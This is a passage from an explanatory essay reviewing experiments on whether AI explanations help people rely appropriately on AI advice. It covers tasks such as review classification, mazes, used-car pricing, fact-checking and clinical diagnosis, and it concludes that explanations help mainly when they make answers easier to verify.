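The experiments have other limits as evidence of what happens in a hospital or a bank. Participants were novices at the task in 20 of the 22 experiments, and seven experiments used a simulated system. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underuse, although the user in the example above lost more right answers to underuse than to overreliance.

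### Experiments before 2025

When a system is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. This could account for several early experiments in which explanations seemed to improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the studies the paper compared, the system alone was more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people correctly identified hotel reviews as genuine or fake 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the system's help, while the system alone was correct 87% of the time.

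Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the system were about equally good. Participants decided whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions like those used for admission to American law schools. The system was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, paid bonuses for accuracy, and ended up with about 100 participants for each version of each task. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence in it. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this could be words highlighted by LIME, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

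On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% for people who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% for those who also saw LIME's highlights. People and the system were more accurate together than either was alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

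In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely think about each explanation and instead form a general view of how competent the system is. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated system identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

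When the system picked the wrong ingredient, participants who had immediately seen its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those whom the design had slowed down. The first group found the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases, and the second in 27%. People working without any system found it in 49%, so bad advice greatly reduced accuracy even among participants who had to think first.

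Over all the meals, however, the two groups with advice found the right ingredient about equally often, 56% and 57% of the time. These figures imply that when the system was right, the slowed-down group found the right ingredient less often, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. Making people think seems to have led them to follow less of the system's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. The experiment doesn't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who saw the system's advice also saw an explanation.

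Reported trust can be misleading. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they trusted the system more were more likely to follow it when it chose the wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it chose the right one. The usual way of measuring reliance may also be misleading. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure with several steps, typically asking for the participant's own answer before showing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues used this as one of their ways to reduce overreliance, so such experiments may find less overreliance than there would be in a clinic where the alarm sounds before clinicians have made their own judgment.

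### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. People check an output when they expect checking to be worth the effort, as the doctor did with her alarms. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the whole task oneself.

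In five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could therefore check the suggestion by following the path to see whether it crossed a wall.

In the experiment on difficulty, which had 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it, so the explanation saves them little time. The researchers also tried explanations that were harder to use, such as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), and found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to check.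 Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

These results refute the claim that explanations can't reduce overreliance unless something forces people to think. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test, because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation containing a visible mistake. If a fever with some other cause sets off a false infection alarm, SHAP will give the fever a large share of the score, just as it would for an infected patient, so the explanation contains no similar mistake for the doctor to notice.

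### Clinicians and a biased system

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians, including doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible, and were right 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate system raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

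The researchers also showed the clinicians systems they had deliberately biased, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These systems lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays, which could reveal that the system was relying on something irrelevant. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that such systems could be biased, so clinicians with some training might have made better use of the maps.

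Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed gains.

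The pattern makes sense because people who are better at a task than their adviser are probably better at judging when to override it. People who are worse than their adviser will often mistake a right answer for an error, as the user with the 90% adviser did seven times.

### Used cars in 2026

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, sorted every decision in their experiment into the four outcomes. They asked 240 non-professionals with experience of buying or assessing used cars to each judge whether the prices of 16 cars in German advertisements were reasonable. Three automotive experts established the right answers. The language model GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was correct for 75% of them.

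The model judged each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications, such as mileage and age, and once from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both. These are the outcomes as percentages of all decisions:

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
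|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With separate verdicts, each explained | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Every group was less accurate than the model alone. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, which together lowered overall accuracy from the model's 75% to 63.9%. In every group, participants lost more right answers by overriding good advice than by accepting bad advice, though the difference was slight among those who saw the most information.

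Mishra and colleagues report that explanations increased appropriate reliance, which they define as the share of correct decisions. That share can rise just because people follow a fairly accurate system more often. On average across the relevant groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore no good evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. The experiment can't exclude a small improvement, since each participant received wrong advice on only four cars.

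More worryingly, participants treated agreement between the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications as confirmation that its overall advice was right. Agreement was no evidence of this, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, displaying them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, displaying them made almost no difference. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they weren't independent opinions.

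The shift towards following advice helped here because the advice was usually right. Whether it would help elsewhere depends on a, the share of advice that is right:

correct decisions = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

People who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. People who saw everything followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. When 75% of the advice is right (a = 75%), the formula gives the 61.8% and 66.9% in the table. If people followed and overrode less accurate advice at the same rates, the fuller display would stop helping once a fell below about 47%. On the ward where only 8% of infection alarms are true, it would reduce correct decisions about alarms from 46% to 39%.

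### Reading the evidence instead of the explanation

Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants learned how the system had reached its verdict but nothing new about the car. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people information closer to what they needed. They asked 208 members of the public to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The model was right about half of them. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and the model's certainty, and could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

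One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The third group saw no real explanation, only the verdict and the certainty restated in a sentence. These are the shares of verdicts that each group used:

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
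| Certainty explained | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but explanations did not significantly change how often they used either. Explanations did reduce how much participants read, apparently without making their decisions worse. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one.

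Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links. Warren and colleagues think their rate was higher partly because the documents opened beside the verdict. They had also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable and given them five minutes for each claim, longer than many doctors could spend on an alarm.

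Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence greatly helps people make decisions. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every group had the documents, so it could not measure how much they helped. Participants could also choose to do more research without penalty, whereas a doctor who postpones a decision may harm her patient.

People who trusted the system more said they used the documents less, as one would expect if trusting something means not checking it. The paper also reports that people with more trust followed the system more often overall but less often within each of the three groups. Both can be true of the same measurements only if the groups differed greatly in average trust, and they didn't.

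The documents' credibility was also hard to judge because the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some participants relied instead on whether a document contained statistics, so they could easily have believed a false claim that included a percentage.

### Professionals with language models

Trials with doctors show both underuse and overreliance. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored about 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but mostly failed to benefit from them. Part of the shortfall may have come from asking poor questions rather than rejecting good advice.

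In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model would mislead doctors trained in the use of AI. They gave 44 such doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors. Their training evidently didn't protect them from fluent but wrong recommendations.

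Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. A language model read the clinicians' notes in the background and warned them if it found a likely mistake. Clinicians with this system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits. Patients' reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

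The Nairobi system partly resembles the version of the meal task in which people had to decide first. The clinician examines the patient and starts writing a plan, and the model interrupts only if it detects a problem. She then has to compare two specific proposals, which is easier than looking for mistakes in advice she received before forming a view. This may be why the system worked, but the study didn't compare it with one that gave advice at the start.

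The three trials show how professionals perform when given advice with reasons. They can't show what the reasons contributed, because none of them compared a model that gave reasons with the same model giving only its answer.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from how accurate the system was compared with the people it advised. An explanation that only persuades people to follow the system will look like a success if the system is much more accurate than they are. When the two are about equally accurate, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the same persuasion corrects some of people's answers and makes others wrong.

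Whether explanations help also depends partly on how much effort they save in checking the output. Explanations reduced overreliance in large mazes, where following a line is far quicker than searching for the way out. For a short beer review, reading the highlighted words takes almost as much effort as reading the whole review. A hospital can make checking easier without changing the software's reasoning, for example by placing the original laboratory report next to the alarm instead of three menus away.

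Expertise has less consistent effects. Among Mishra and colleagues' participants, those who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. But they also cite research on medical images in which more detailed outputs helped the less experienced users most. A marked-up image can teach a novice something that a specialist would see without it, but the specialist is more likely to notice when a mark is in the wrong place. Expertise in the subject isn't enough by itself, since Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians still lost accuracy when the system was biased.

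Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the advice about a meal was wrong, making people think first improved their complete answers only if they enjoyed demanding mental work. A hospital that tests an interface on its most motivated doctors may therefore overestimate how well it will work for the rest.

### Are poor explanations to blame?

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments used poor ones. LIME's highlights can be unstable, heat maps are vague, and a language model's explanation of its answer may leave out what influenced it. Better explanations might still help users trust the right outputs.

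Bansal and colleagues tested part of this reply. Participants in their pilot study had complained about confusing explanations, so in the main experiment one of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases from the reviews by hand. More participants found the hand-picked phrases useful, but accuracy was no better than with the highlights from LIME. For the law questions, people wrote all the explanations, using a test-preparation book.

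This shouldn't be surprising, because the researcher had to support whichever answer the system gave, which for the law questions meant writing a plausible argument for each wrong choice. A clear, convincing explanation makes an answer easier to accept whether it is right or wrong. To judge the advice, the user needs explanations to be convincing more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If she finds 90% of explanations for right advice convincing and 85% of those for wrong advice, being convinced is very weak evidence that the advice is right, raising a 75% chance only to about 76%. Better writing could raise both percentages without helping her tell right advice from wrong.

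Making explanations more faithful doesn't solve this problem either. A perfectly faithful explanation would tell a car buyer how the model weighed the mileage, but she would still need to know whether that weighting was sensible. For the same reason, a model that people can read may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its predictions could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they paid attention to the model's reasoning instead of the case.

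Better explanations can help users when they make the system's answers easier to check. In the maze task, a path was a better explanation than a heat map because anyone could find the error in it when the answer was wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and a system together outperform either one alone, and that they do so only when they let people verify the answer. On that view, poor explanations are partly to blame for this, and improving them means making answers easier to verify rather than making the explanations more complete, readable or persuasive.

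Explanations let users check a system's output in some tasks but not in others. If the explanation for a sepsis alarm lists an impossible potassium reading, the doctor can see at once that the alarm is false. But if it lists a real fever that has some other cause, the explanation won't reveal the mistake, and the doctor will learn more from the blood culture.
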